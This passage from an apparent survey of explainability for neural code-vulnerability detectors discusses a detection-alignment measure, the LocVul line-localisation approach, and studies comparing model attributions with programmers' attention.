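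DA = Σ min(r_l, g_l) / Σ max(r_l, g_l)

The numerator is the total score of the flawed lines. The denominator is the number of flawed lines plus the total score of all the other lines. A value of 1 means every flawed line has the maximum score and every other line has 0. A vulnerable function that the detector misses counts as 0.

The researchers fine-tuned three transformers, CodeBERT, LineVul and CodeT5, on each of three datasets and tested them all on BigVul. They calculated line scores with four methods: first-layer attention, last-layer attention, AttnLRP (a version of relevance propagation) and integrated gradients. The table gives the range across the four methods. It omits LineVul fine-tuned on PrimeVul because that model detected almost nothing.

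| Training data | Detector | F1 | Detection alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.094–0.124 |
| BigVul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.085–0.121 |
| BigVul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.078–0.122 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.101–0.118 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.091–0.128 |
| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.092–0.138 |
| PrimeVul | CodeBERT | 0.17 | 0.0001 or less |
| PrimeVul | CodeT5 | 0.29 | 0.005–0.011 |

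Pintore and colleagues found an F1 above 0.9 but an alignment of about 0.1, and they conclude that code outside the flawed lines drives most of the correct predictions.

The scale may make this result look worse than it is. In one function, the flaw was a `strcpy` call on line 14. That line scored 0.35 and the denominator was 8.39, so the alignment was 0.04. Even if line 14 had scored the maximum of 1, with the other scores unchanged, the alignment would have been only 0.12. Many middling scores on harmless lines can therefore produce a low value even when the flawed line ranks first.

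Comparing the alignment values with a simple baseline supports the conclusion better than comparing them with 1. A method that gave every line a score of 1 would have an alignment equal to the share of flawed lines, and according to Al Debeyan and colleagues the median share in BigVul's vulnerable functions is 7%. The two accurate detectors' alignment of 0.08 to 0.12 is only slightly higher. The limit on input length also lowers the values, because 426 of the 1,055 vulnerable test functions were too long to fit.

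Comparisons between training sets are less reliable because the measure scores missed vulnerabilities as zero but doesn't penalize false alarms. A detector that flags almost everything therefore avoids the zeros. This may be why the detectors trained on Devign have normal alignment despite an F1 of about 0.1.

In the `strcpy` example, a CodeBERT detector trained on Devign gave high scores to several harmless lines, including a call to `memcpy`. Among Devign's 10,018 vulnerable training functions, `memcpy` occurs 766 times, while only 36 functions contain `strcpy`. Pintore and colleagues suggest that the detector associates `memcpy` with vulnerability. The counts are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it, because `memcpy` may be just as common in harmless functions.

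The argument also depends on the line scores being faithful. If attention or integrated gradients misrepresent the detector, a low alignment could be due to the explanation method instead. This is less likely because four measures gave similar results. A direct check would be to delete the flawed lines and see how far the probability falls, as *Beyond Fidelity* did with masks on older detectors.

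### Training a model to output the lines

If the aim is to find the flaw, a second model can learn from labelled lines. LocVul uses a CodeBERT classifier to flag functions. It then passes each flagged function to CodeT5, which Kalouptsoglou and colleagues trained to write out the flawed lines. CodeT5 sometimes writes a line that isn't in the function, such as `copyString(buffer, input);` instead of `strcpy(buffer, input);`. LocVul replaces it with the most similar line from the function. It then adds the remaining lines in their original order to complete the ranking.

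The researchers compared this with ranking the lines by the CodeBERT classifier's attention. They repeated the experiment ten times on BigVul and averaged the results.

| Measure | LocVul | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Top-10 accuracy | 82.8% | 71.4% |
| Share of a function's flawed lines in the top 10 | 79.0% | 57.7% |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Median number of initial false alarms | 0 | 2 |
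| Code read to find 20% of flawed lines | 0.57% | 0.61% |
| Flawed lines found in the top 1% of code | 29.8% | 28.6% |

LocVul usually put a flawed line first, and for about 60% of the vulnerable functions it returned exactly the labelled lines. Reading effort hardly differed between the two methods. Both rank lines only in functions that the same classifier has flagged. The classifier has already ruled out most of the code by then, so it probably determines much of the result on those two measures.

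Attention's top-10 accuracy was 6.4 points higher in this experiment than in the original LineVul study. Kalouptsoglou and colleagues attribute this mainly to having removed functions with incomplete line labels from the test data. The difference is more than half of LocVul's lead, which is a reason not to compare percentages from different papers.

The study's comparison is fair as a guide to which tool works better in practice, but CodeT5 learned from thousands of examples with the flawed lines marked, while the classifier learned only which functions were vulnerable. The result shows that line labels are valuable for localisation, not that attention or any other explanation method misrepresented the classifier.

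LocVul may also have learned patterns specific to BigVul. In experiments by Pintore and colleagues, CodeT5 and LineVul detectors trained on BigVul had an F1 above 0.9, but no detector trained on another dataset exceeded 0.29 on the same test functions. Kalouptsoglou and colleagues recommend testing their approach on other datasets and languages. Like Alon and David's segmentation network, CodeT5 doesn't explain the classifier's prediction.

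None of these localisation studies ranked lines by deleting them one at a time:

| Study | Scores tested |
|---|---|
| Wattanakriengkrai and colleagues | LIME |
| Cheng and colleagues | LIME, SHAP, gradients, relevance propagation, DeepLift and methods for graph networks |
| Marchetto | SHAP |
| Al Debeyan and colleagues | Integrated gradients |
| Pintore and colleagues | Attention, AttnLRP and integrated gradients |
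| Kalouptsoglou and colleagues | Attention |

LIME and SHAP do perturb the input, but they combine many edits that each change several tokens. Kalouptsoglou and colleagues chose attention because the LineVul study had found it better at locating flaws than five other methods, all based on gradients or on passing scores back through the network. None of those methods tests deletion, so leave-one-line-out could do better or worse than the figures above. It would still have the same problem when a detector doesn't use the flawed lines.

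### Agreement with programmers

Some researchers compare attributions with the parts of the input that people consider important. In *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers When Generating Code?*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied models that write programs from English descriptions. People marked the words they thought mattered for solving the task. Of twelve ways to calculate which words the model relied on, a perturbation method came closest to the human choices, and programmers in a user study preferred it.

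Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?*, found no such agreement in models that summarize code. They recorded programmers' eye movements during the same task, compared how often and how long people looked at each piece of code with its SHAP values, and found no statistically significant relationship.

The two results are compatible. SHAP is also a perturbation method, so the difference isn't simply between perturbation and other approaches. Kou and colleagues ranked twelve methods, and the best of them can still be far from human judgment. They found that the models and the programmers consistently focused on different words. The eye-tracking study tested whether one method had any detectable relationship with gaze.

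The human measures also differ. Someone who marks a word has decided that it matters, but someone may look at a line for a long time because it is important, because it is confusing, or because they are looking for the end of a loop. The inputs were English descriptions in one study and source code in the other, and people probably agree more easily on the relevant words in a short description than on the relevant tokens in a program.

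Neither study examined a classifier or scored whole lines, so both are only indirect evidence about leave-one-line-out attribution. Agreement with people is also a poor test of faithfulness when a detector relies on something people would ignore, such as the comment in the three-line example.
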